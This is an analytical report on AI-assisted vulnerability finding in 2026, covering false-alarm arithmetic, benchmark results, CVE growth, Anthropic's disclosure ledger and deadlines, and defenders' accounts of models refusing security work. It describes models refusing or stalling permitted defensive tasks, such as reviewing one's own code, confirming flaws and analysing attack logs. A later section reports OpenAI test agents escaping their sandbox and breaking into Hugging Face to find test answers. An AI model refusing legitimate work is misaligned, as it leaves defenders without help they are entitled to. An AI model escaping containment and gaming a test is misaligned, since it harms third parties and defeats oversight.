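### How a 2% error rate makes most reports wrong

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes an earlier trial of two coding assistants on 11 open-source web applications with more than 800,000 lines of Python. Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 of the assistants' reports by hand. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities, or 14% of its reports. OpenAI's Codex, running o4-mini, found 21, or 18% of its reports.

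The results varied widely between applications and between runs. All ten of Claude Code's reports of the invoice type of flaw were right in one application, and all seven were wrong in another. Three identical runs on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings. Semgrep couldn't say how many flaws the assistants had missed, because nobody knew how many the applications contained.

A model can have a precision of 14% and still judge most of the code it reads correctly. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, 5 of which contain a flaw. A model finds 60% of the flaws and raises a false alarm on 2% of the sound functions.

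The model correctly reports 3 of the 5 flawed functions and wrongly reports 2% of the 995 sound ones, or about 20. Only 3 of its about 23 reports are real flaws, so its precision is about 13%. Most of its reports are wrong even though it judged 98% of the sound functions correctly, because there are so many more sound functions than flawed ones.

In general, if *b* is the share of functions with a flaw, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound functions that the model wrongly reports, then

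precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Precision therefore depends on the program as well as the model. If 50 of the 1,000 functions were flawed, the same model would make 30 true reports and 19 false ones, a precision of 61%. If only one were flawed, precision would drop to about 3%. A model will have lower precision on a program with few flaws, like curl, than on a hastily written web shop, even if it analyzes both equally well.

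Researchers use the term "false positive rate" in two ways. Semgrep gives Claude Code a rate of 86%, meaning that 86% of Claude Code's *reports* were wrong. Other researchers mean the share of *sound code* that a model flags, which is 2% in the example. Anyone comparing two tools has to find out which rate each seller means.

The example can also include a checking step of the kind that Cloudflare and Anthropic use. If a second agent keeps 90% of the true reports and rejects 90% of the false ones (these rates are also invented), an average of 2.7 true reports and 2 false ones remain. Precision rises from 13% to about 57%, while recall falls only from 60% to 54%. A stricter checker that keeps 70% of the true reports and rejects 98% of the false ones raises precision to about 84% but lowers recall to 42%.

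A good checker also lets the first agent search more freely. If the search now finds 80% of the flaws and raises false alarms on 6% of the sound functions, it produces 4 true reports and about 60 false ones. A checker that keeps 90% of the true reports and rejects 98% of the false ones leaves 3.6 and 1.2. Precision is then 75% and recall 72%, both far better than with the original search alone. This assumes that the checker can recognise sound code. If it makes the same mistakes as the searcher, the gain shrinks.

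### Safe code that looks dangerous

*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, introduces the Deception Benchmark, a set of 14,822 code samples in 16 languages that tests this ability. AWS scores only 9,695 of them, about half flawed and half safe, and mixes in the rest to make the test harder to game. The safe samples contain a pattern that usually indicates a flaw, along with something that makes it harmless.

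Most of the scored samples come in versions that differ by a subtle fix. In the others, the code stays the same and its surroundings change. For example, a network rule might block the attack, so the model has to read both the rule and the code. For the web shop, an equivalent sample would be an invoice page that doesn't check ownership itself but sits behind a component that has already checked it.

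AWS tested 12 models in two ways. In the first, the model simply classified the code. In the second, "proof-of-exploit" prompting, it had to reason about whether an attack could succeed. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | False alarms, direct | Misses, direct | False alarms, proof-of-exploit | Misses, proof-of-exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
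| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |

Under direct prompting, the 12 models caught nearly every real flaw, but only because they flagged so much code, including between 41% and 99% of the safe code. Proof-of-exploit prompting reduced the false alarms, but the models then missed between 7% and 44% of the real flaws. AWS considers a model fit for production use only if its false-alarm and miss rates are both below 10%, and no model met that standard with either prompt.

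These rates don't apply to ordinary code. AWS tested the samples on leading models and discarded those that the models easily got right. The benchmark therefore measures models on the hardest cases, while most functions in a real program don't look dangerous at all. AWS's reported precision, mostly in the mid-50s under direct prompting, also depends on the share of samples that are flawed, which is half in this benchmark.

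The models had a single pass and no tools. A harness would let them look for the missing check elsewhere or try out an attack. AWS doubts that this solves the problem, because a successful attack proves that a flaw is real, but nothing comparable proves that code is safe. It also argues that repeating a poor judgement doesn't improve it. The objection is fair if the same model is asked the same question again, but weaker if a second agent gets new evidence, such as the file containing the check or a test result. AWS didn't measure such systems.

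### What has changed since 2025

Semgrep's figures of 14% and 18% come from models that are now long out of date. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best results on CyberGym, an academic test built from flaws in C and C++ programs, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. CyberGym doesn't measure false alarms, but the AWS results suggest progress there too. Opus 5 wrongly flagged 41.5% of the safe samples under direct prompting, compared with 91.3% for Opus 4.6. However, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the older GPT-5.4 with both prompts.

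Better models explain only part of the difference between Semgrep's 14% and the 94% on Anthropic's dashboard. Semgrep gave its assistants a simple prompt and counted every report. Anthropic's early campaign favoured flaws that cause a crash, and outside firms mostly review the candidates that look most serious. We can't tell from these two numbers how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from how the flaws were selected.

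Even so, the people who receive the reports have noticed an improvement. Curl's developers used to get reports about functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. By October 2026, Stenberg (2026) was objecting in *ignore the slop* to calling AI-made reports "slop", because they are now "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy".

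## How have capable models changed the work of securing software?

After receiving an accurate bug report, a program's maintainers still have to reproduce the flaw, decide whether it matters, fix it and make sure the fix breaks nothing else. According to Anthropic's guide to securing source code, the engineer who found a bug used to triage it as well, because finding it took more effort. Now a model can produce a hundred candidate bugs in a morning, and the bottleneck has moved to checking, triage and patching. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of patches for 97.

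### From a report to a safer computer

Suppose a model finds a flaw in the open-source library that the web shop uses to create PDF invoices. The shop becomes safer only after the library's maintainers accept the report, merge a fix and release a new version, and the shop installs it. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes these steps and argues that the number of reported flaws is a poor measure of progress, because most security work comes after discovery.

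SRLabs, a security consultancy, gives an example from February 2026, just after Anthropic announced the first 500 high-severity flaws it had found. Joe Malcolm looked up the three flaws Anthropic had described in detail and posted his findings on a public mailing list. None of the three seemed to have a CVE number, and two had no fix in a released version. Malcolm suggested that the maintainers might disagree with Anthropic about how much the flaws mattered.

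Models can take over some of the later work, though a person still has to approve each repair. Among the teams that Anthropic advised, adding an agent that tries to disprove each finding roughly halved the share of findings that nobody could exploit. Requiring that agent to build a working proof of concept brought false alarms close to zero. Other teams used a model to clear hundreds of stale reports from their backlogs in days. These results are anecdotes, like most of the guide's evidence.

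AI also adds to the amount of code that needs checking. SRLabs cites a survey by Sonar, a seller of code-checking tools, in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SRLabs' auditors study a program by hand first and use AI late, to check their work. They found that when they start with AI, they spend their time sorting its output before they understand the program.

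### A hundred thousand CVEs

VulnCheck's count of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November and stood at 100,222 that afternoon, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. Both figures are more than twice the 2025 total of 48,196 reported by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research unit.

Much of the growth is recent. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 57,883 CVEs for the first eight months of the year. If its count is comparable with the others, about 40,000 more followed in the ten or eleven weeks to mid-November. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that by the middle of the year, the numbers were already running more than 46% above the forecast from FIRST, an international association of security response teams.

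Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted search drives "a majority of what we're seeing". FIRST also cites AI, along with changes in how people report flaws. For example, the CVE Program now lets more organisations issue numbers, so the catalogue includes some flaws that would once have gone unnumbered. Epoch AI, a research institute, tried to avoid such distortions by looking only at 21 large organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. It still found a spike, and considers it almost certain that easier discovery explains some of it.

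The CVE total can double in a year just because people search harder. A CVE's number shows roughly when somebody catalogued the flaw, which can be decades after a programmer introduced it. Mythos found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system, for example, and it counts towards the recent total. New software might also be getting worse, but we can't tell from the total.

Talos thinks models are working through a stock of old flaws and expects the surge to level off when they finish, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Anthropic's guide gives this view some support, since it reports that the first scan of a program usually produces the most findings. But Mythos found plenty of flaws in Firefox after Opus 4.6 had already searched it, so each better model could start the count rising again.

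### How many of the flaws do attackers use?

Attackers appear to exploit very few of the flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, and Cornelißen reports that it has stayed there while the number of flaws has grown.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, calculates the 1.4% figure for VulnCheck by dividing the number of flaws newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026 (495) by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Many of the 495 were older flaws that attackers had only just begun to use, so 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will use a flaw published this year. Zero Day Clock does not divide the two counts, because assigning CVE numbers to more flaws increases the number of published CVEs but not the number of exploited flaws.

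Flaws also take time to reach VulnCheck's list. For those added in the first half of 2026, the median time between publication and listing was 80 days. If the monthly counts above are right, roughly two-fifths of this year's CVEs were less than 80 days old in mid-November. Garrity thinks it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up.

A more useful number is how many flaws attackers exploit within 31 days of publication. It was roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, even though far more flaws were available. This suggests that a shortage of flaws hadn't been limiting attackers. However, most of the surge came later. In October, Talos found that the number of CVEs had risen 105% from a year earlier, while additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. So exploitation is growing, but much more slowly than discovery.

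Flaws found with AI don't seem especially dangerous. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery. But all lists of exploited flaws leave out attacks that nobody noticed. VulnCheck runs decoy computers with real vulnerabilities to see who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws on these computers, only 12 of which were on the government's list.

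### Microsoft's October

Microsoft publishes its security fixes once a month. Until June 2026, each release averaged about 100 fixes, by Talos's count. September's release had 975 and October's had 1,415, which is more than a year's worth at the old rate. Talos did not judge that the danger had risen in proportion. In October, 85 of the flaws were critical, and attackers were already exploiting one.

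The 1,415 fixes show that Microsoft can now repair flaws at a rate that would have seemed implausible until recently. They don't show how many flaws remain, or how many of the repaired ones attackers will later use. Microsoft bundles its Windows fixes, so an office doesn't have to install 1,415 separate updates, but it does have to test whether its own programs still work after a much larger change.

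Other large companies have had similar increases. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, included over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies find and fix the flaws internally, and unlike most open-source projects, they can assign engineers to a backlog.

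### Who got Mythos first

Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks both had early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic limited the programme to about 50 partners because it considered the model too dangerous to release to the public. Mythos had turned flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) also lists Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud company, Cisco, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation as partners.

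Large vendors came first because billions of people use their software. One repair at Apple or Microsoft protects a great many computers, and the companies could make these repairs before attackers had a comparable model. The security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie call this order "sensible" in their April essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security). They argue that models also work best on such software because their training data includes so much of it.

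Schneier and Lie object that this leaves out software for medical devices, factories, power grids and regional banks. A model is probably weaker there because it has seen less code of that kind. An attacker who knows the field could make up for that weakness, but Anthropic's engineers don't know enough to check these systems themselves. Schneier and Lie therefore want access for outside researchers and specialists, such as people who work on medical device security. They also object to a private company deciding alone whose systems get defended first.

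The argument is plausible, though Schneier and Lie offer no measurements of how models perform on software such as that in an insulin pump. They also point out that AISLE reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. This makes the danger to a hospital more immediate, because an attacker may not need Mythos. But the pump's maker could also have started searching its own code without an invitation from Anthropic.

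Anthropic first widened the programme in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In October, it merged Glasswing with its scheme for verified security professionals, and the combined programme has three tiers of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

### 217 fixes, or 629?

In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the project was finding many vulnerabilities but almost none had a patch, and that there was "something fishy about the data". He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

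Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report in open-source software. At first, an entry contains little more than a date and a hash, which is a short code computed from the details of the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they haven't changed. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the finding is correct.

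*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's analysis of the ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. After VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 remained. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed, reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and not yet reported the other 193. VulnCheck called the 217 fixes "a staggering failure", particularly because the number had risen by only 15 since early September.

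But Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched flaws for the same day. KIberblick explains that these are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, and that the ledger marks only 217 of them as fixed. Secrecy probably explains the gap. The ledger reveals which project a flaw belongs to only when the disclosure period ends, yet in September VulnCheck could already see that the fixed entries came from 113 projects, so Anthropic seems to mark a flaw as fixed only once it has published the details. If so, the rise of 15 reflects how slowly Anthropic publishes and is weak evidence of how fast maintainers fix flaws.

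Not all of the 4,866 unfixed reports have been neglected. In early September, the ledger had fewer than 2,300 entries that were not fixed, withdrawn or duplicates. By November it had 5,059, so Anthropic had added more than half of them in the previous eight weeks. Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, so some of these flaws may be older than they look, but many were probably still within the 90 days that maintainers then had to fix them. Anthropic also warns that the reports it sent without outside review may include false alarms, which need no fix.

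Patching has also sped up, though from a very low level. By May, maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws Anthropic reported. By November, they had patched 12% of a total three times as large. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact than confirmed flaws, but a lagging one, because patches take a long time to make. It adds that a released patch may not be widely installed.

By comparison, KIberblick says its own scanning service reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and that 80% of those flaws have been fixed. Its average of eight flaws per project is close to Anthropic's of about seven and a half, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. KIberblick attributes its rate to checking every finding before a maintainer sees it. The age of the reports could matter just as much, but KIberblick doesn't give it.

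VulnCheck also counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them. Anthropic's own reports therefore account for very little of the surge in CVEs. The count doesn't measure Glasswing as a whole, because it mostly leaves out vulnerabilities that partners find in their own products.

Poireault asked Anthropic about the criticism but had received no reply when the article appeared on 11 November. Five days later, Anthropic changed its policy in a way that addressed one older complaint. Garrity had written in July that more than 150 findings were past Anthropic's own publication deadline. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that some serious flaws are overdue, gives their maintainers another 30 days, and promises to publish the reports after that.

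### The people who receive the reports

Many of the maintainers who handle vulnerability reports are volunteers. Better reports have solved the problem of bogus ones but left these maintainers with more work. A maintainer can discard a report about a function that doesn't exist, but a correct report needs checking, a fix, tests and a release, and it usually has to stay secret until the release is ready.

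Curl has repeatedly changed its rules to cope with vulnerability reports. In January 2026, it stopped paying rewards for reported vulnerabilities, to discourage the poor reports it was then receiving. It also moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub. It went back in February, partly because it needed to discuss reports without leaking details through notification emails and to keep track of people who abused the system.

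By autumn, the problem was the number of reports, which curl called an "avalanche". In response, since 26 October it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues. Attackers can read these issues too, but the team no longer has to keep the flaws secret, and anyone can help fix them. curl keeps coordinated disclosure for more serious flaws, where it matters most.

The change in the quality of bug reports is also visible for the Linux kernel. Anthropic argues that maintainers have gone from receiving "mostly slop" to receiving good reports, citing a curl blog post for the slop and a message on a kernel mailing list for the good reports. Its dashboard lists two published, high-severity kernel flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account on a computer gain greater control over it. The kernel runs on so many servers and phones that finding even two such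 flaws justifies a lot of unpaid time spent reading bug reports.

Heavy reporting can also lead maintainers to change code for the wrong reasons. OpenSC, a library for smart cards, used a standard text-joining function that automated tools often flag as risky. A developer proposed replacing it, citing those flags as a reason. Eli Schwartz, who raised the case in the same mailing-list discussion as Malcolm, thought the aim was to stop the reports, and that the maintainers may not have believed the change made OpenSC much safer. The change probably did no harm, but if maintainers made a habit of this, they would spend their time on whatever produces the most reports, which may not be what puts users at most risk.

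It is harder to choose which reports to open and fix first when inflated severity ratings make nearly all of them look urgent. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

By default, people review Anthropic's vulnerability reports before sending them to maintainers, which is slow. Projects can now join a free scanning service and get reports as soon as the scan is finished, without that review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) notes that many projects are already overwhelmed, and describes the service as meant for those that can keep up with serious flaws. The service is voluntary, but it moves the work of checking from paid reviewers to maintainers, and the projects with the fewest people have to keep waiting for reviewed reports.

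### Shorter deadlines

Coordinated disclosure depends on a deadline. If the maker of a program hasn't fixed a flaw by then, the finder publishes it, which gives the maker a reason to hurry and lets users protect themselves. Anthropic has allowed 90 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days if they are high-severity or critical and 45 otherwise.

Anthropic gives two reasons for a shorter period of secrecy. Models can help write fixes, so fixing a flaw should take less time. If one model can find a flaw, it is also increasingly likely that someone else will find it. A long period of secrecy is then less useful, because an attacker may discover the flaw before users are told about it.

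Some evidence supports the second reason. VulnCheck found several entries in the ledger where a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. It also describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. These finders were all defenders, but attackers can use models too. Anthropic says rediscovery is becoming more common but does not publish a rate, so outsiders can't tell whether 30 days is about right or much too short.

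The new deadlines will be hard on small projects. Someone who takes three months to fix a flaw today may also be behind on forty other reports. Anthropic promises to include a patch or workaround where possible, and to agree on a pace before sending a project a large number of findings. It will also negotiate longer deadlines for software that is difficult to update, such as critical infrastructure. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, and the limit for flaws that attackers are already using remains seven days.

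### The race after a fix

Releasing a fix protects only the people who install it. For everyone else, it can increase the danger, because the fix reveals that the older version has a flaw and gives a skilled reader an idea of where it is. Defenders and attackers then start work at the same time. The web shop has to learn that its PDF library has a new version, check that invoices still print correctly and install it. An attacker who works out the flaw can use it against every shop that hasn't yet installed the new version.

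The maker can't avoid this race by keeping the fix quiet, because users need a reason to update and the changed code in open-source software is public. The maker can only hold back the details that would help an attacker most. Anthropic waits 45 days after a patch before sharing full technical details, and will shorten this to 30 days in January.

On 8 November 2026, VulnCheck published a batch of CVEs for OpenEMR, a free program for medical records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began using five of the flaws against VulnCheck's decoys within 24 hours and made more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. OpenEMR's makers estimate that 100,000 medical providers use it, so it is a fair example of the kind of software Schneier and Lie were worried about.

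Most flaws never attract such attention, and those that do usually take longer. But the median time between publication and known exploitation has fallen to 80 days, from 120 in 2025. Defenders are often slower. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Poireault's magazine reported in October. Attackers had begun exploiting 23% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list for the first half of 2026 by the day the CVE appeared, down from 29% in 2025.

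Nobody can install 100,000 fixes at once, so the order matters. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now recommends patching within as little as three days when, for example, attackers are already using a flaw or the affected computer is exposed to the internet. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, likewise advises security teams to consider exploitation, exposure and harm to the business, because a severity score alone isn't enough. By that standard, the web shop should update its PDF library before fixing a higher-scoring flaw in a program that runs only on a stockroom computer.

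## Which security requests have models refused?

Attackers sometimes begin using a flaw within a day of its publication, so a defender can lose time when a model declines to help. Since June 2026, several defenders have publicly described this happening to them. Some had asked a model to review code, others to help confirm that a flaw was real, and one company to help it understand an attack on its own systems.

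### Hugging Face's attack logs

The best-known case involves Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped from their isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetched software for them, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Redwood Research counts about 700 agents that took part.

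Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, but it also had to find out what they had done from a log of more than 17,000 entries. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the log to leading commercial models hosted by their providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and Hugging Face concluded that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

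The team then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says its AI agents reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis didn't send the stolen passwords and keys in the log outside the company.

Much of this work involved decoding. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes passages from the company's later report, in which Hugging Face explains that the intruders had encrypted their code and that GLM 5.2 helped decipher most of it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after decoding them. This mattered because a company can't be sure it has replaced every stolen key unless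 it knows which keys the intruder copied.

The disclosure of 16 July doesn't name the models that failed. The software developer Simon Willison guessed that they came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Eleven days later, Hugging Face published a fuller report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the report states that the team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names the same two models, as does noze. All three accounts rely on Hugging Face's word, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

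Hugging Face's two accounts don't quite match. The first says using the commercial models "did not work", while the second says they refused a large part of the work, which implies they did the rest. The first also mentions "providers", but the models named later all come from Anthropic, so perhaps another company's model refused as well. It is also unclear whether Claude itself declined or a safeguard classifier stopped the requests. The word "blocked" suggests a classifier, but people often use "blocked" and "refused" interchangeably.

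None of these accounts includes how much time the team lost. It can't have been very long, because Hugging Face published its first findings three days after the attack ended. But few companies are as well prepared to run a large open-weight model at short notice. One reader asked in the comments under the disclosure whether a smaller model would be good enough for a firm without the hardware to run a large one.

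Hugging Face also has a commercial interest, since its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them. He told Fortune that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He also mentioned the risk that a provider might flag a defender's account, though he didn't say this had happened to Hugging Face. On the same day, a Hugging Face employee published a guide to running open models for defence (Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*).

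The refusals themselves are still easy to believe, because Hugging Face named the models, published the details under its own name and said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But it hasn't published the blocked requests, so outsiders can't see what triggered the safeguards.

### Reviews of one's own code

Hugging Face had given the models real attack code, which safeguards might reasonably flag. Models have also refused requests to review ordinary source code, which look much less suspicious.

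Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded the online education company Coursera, describes such a case in a letter to his readers (Ng (2026), *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*). His team had just released OpenWorker, an open-source agent that does office tasks such as preparing documents, sending messages and updating calendars. An agent with access to people's messages and calendars is an obvious target for attackers, and the team regularly has models check its code. This time the team asked two coding assistants to review it, Anthropic's Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither finished.

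Ng says Codex did "a decent job" of mapping the ways in which someone might attack OpenWorker, but it refused to go beyond a certain point. Claude Code tried to continue with a less capable model. The letter doesn't name the assistant that did this, but it can only be Claude Code, and Fable 5 is known to hand over to an older model when its safeguards flag a request. An image with the letter shows those safeguards flagging the request for a security scan.

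The team completed the review with two open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. It used OpenWorker itself as the harness, so the program under review also ran the review. Ng writes that this allowed the team to "gain confidence in the security of our system", but he doesn't say whether the models found any flaws, so it's unclear whether the team would have missed any by giving up after the refusals.

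Ng can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker is public, so anybody can call it "our project", and the models had little way to verify that Ng's team was entitled to ask.

The companies whose models refused Ng's requests also had a recent reason to be strict. Forlini reports that in June the American government used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 after reports that its security safeguards could fail, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could vouch for its own safeguards.

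Another, better-documented refusal occurred in the research behind the June controls. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes security specialist Katie Moussouris's description of it. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. They asked only for a review "for security issues", and Fable 5 refused.

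The exact request in this case is known, and it contains no exploit or hint of an attack. Moussouris doesn't mention a refusal by Mythos or Opus. That fits an explanation in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, which says that Fable 5 is based on Mythos and would be just as good at hacking without its safeguards, so Anthropic made them unusually strict for a public model. The refusal seems to come from these safeguards rather than from something all Claude models have learned.

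Users have also run into the safeguards when they weren't looking for flaws. Matt Suiche, who has long worked in security, said that asking for secure code was enough to make Fable hand over to Claude Opus 4.8 (TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026)). He suspected that the safeguards react to security vocabulary. If so, a programmer who asks for a *secure* invoice page for the web shop would get an older model instead of the best one, just for including that word. But this was an outsider's guess, and his quoted remarks don't include the requests he made.

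### Proving that a flaw is real

Some models find a flaw and then stop when the user asks them to act on it. On 19 November 2026, an Estonian developer described such a case in an angry post on a personal blog (techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026)). Just after hackers raised the temperature of a supermarket's freezers in Estonia, the developer asked Claude Code, half seriously, whether a product under development had any security problems that would be easy to fix. Claude Code found a simple oversight that could be fixed by changing one line. The developer told it to go ahead, but the safeguards stopped the work.

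The post doesn't make clear exactly what Claude Code refused to do. According to its summary, the model found the problem and then refused to fix it. But the developer finished the job with GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, which proved that the flaw was real, helped to repair it, and then checked that the repair worked. The proof or the check, rather than the one-line repair, may have triggered Claude Code's safeguards, but we can't tell without a transcript. This matters because a model that won't repair a flaw it has found is much less useful to a defender than one that won't attack it.

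The same developer, techtipsy, describes an earlier kind of refusal more clearly. When a flaw in widely used software becomes public, people often publish proof-of-concept code for exploiting it. The developer wanted to know whether someone could adapt that code to attack the company's own services. Claude refused and suggested an older model, which also resisted.

Professional testers have the same complaint. In July, TechCrunch interviewed people at three security companies, NCC Group, Crowdfense and RemoteThreat. A Ukrainian news site's account of their views says models sometimes refuse to analyse an exploit even when the software's owner has given permission and the researcher only wants to check whether the danger is real (InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026)).

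Chris Anley, NCC Group's chief scientist, says testers need to try to reproduce a suspected flaw because it is almost impossible to tell otherwise how serious it is. The flaw may be out of an attacker's reach, depend on a rare configuration, or not allow what the developers fear. The tester therefore builds a controlled attack, uses it to judge how urgent the repair is, and runs it again afterwards to check that the repair works.

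Anthropic's and Cloudflare's harnesses check their findings in the same way. If a model reports flaws but won't help confirm them, the defender gets the false alarms without the best method of removing them. A developer can easily write the test for the invoice page by hand, using two customer accounts, but writing one for a memory error in a browser can take an expert days.

The other two interviews provide limited evidence about refusals. Paolo Stagno is the technical director of Crowdfense, which buys and sells unknown vulnerabilities. According to InternetUA, his colleagues use commercial models mainly for reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They search for flaws and write exploits with models on their own machines, so that the material doesn't leave the company. An unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, so Crowdfense would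 have a reason to do this even if no model ever refused. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, argues that AI companies' policies are pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM. This is a claim about the whole industry by someone it affects.

InternetUA also reports that models are inconsistent even with users whose identity the company has checked. On different days, the same request may get a full answer, a shortened and safer one, or none. Either of two things could be the cause, since models' answers vary anyway and companies don't announce every change to their safeguards. For someone planning a week of testing, this may be worse than a consistent refusal, because they can't know in advance which tasks the model will finish.

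### Open refusals, half-finished work and weaker models

The table sorts the accounts by task and by what the model did.

| Account | Task | Model | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Analysing an attack | Claude Opus and Fable | Refused much of the work | The company's own reports |
| Ng | Reviewing own code | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Mapped possible attacks, then stopped | A letter to readers |
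| Ng | Reviewing own code | Fable 5 in Claude Code | Offered a less capable model | A letter with an image of the warning |
| Willison | Reviewing code with known flaws | Fable 5 | Refused | Second-hand, but with the exact request |
| TechCrunch | Writing secure code | Fable | Switched to Opus 4.8 | A quotation from one user |
| techtipsy | Finding and fixing a flaw in own product | Claude Code, model not named | Found the flaw, then stopped | A blog post |
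| InternetUA | Confirming a flaw | Not named | Full answer, shortened answer or refusal | Interviews |

An open refusal wastes the least time because the user knows at once that the model won't help and can try something else, as Hugging Face did.

Half-finished work is harder to deal with. Codex gave Ng's team a list of possible attacks but didn't establish which of them would succeed, and a hurried team might mistake such a list for the result of the review rather than a starting point. Codex and, in the November case, Claude Code both helped to look for weaknesses but refused a later step, which resembles the distinction Linder and colleagues draw between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Fable 5 seems to have stopped much earlier, since it objected to the request for a review itself. With so few cases, though, this could easily be a coincidence.

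Switching to a weaker model is sometimes a mild measure, since even Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in Firefox. But Mozilla fixed many more after searching with Mythos Preview, so a defender who has to accept the weaker model may miss many that the stronger one would find. The switch also doesn't guarantee an answer. Hugging Face had trouble with Opus as well as Fable, and the Estonian developer found that the older model objected too.

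None of the accounts describes a clear case of deflection, in which the model answers a safer question than the one the user asked. The shortened answers that InternetUA mentions come closest. The clearest example is still the one OpenAI published, with GPT-5.5 and its "defensive version". Deflection is probably more common than these accounts suggest, because it is easy to overlook. A user who asks whether the invoice page is safe and receives sound general advice about permissions may be satisfied and see no reason to report it.

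### Who reports a refusal, and what the companies reply

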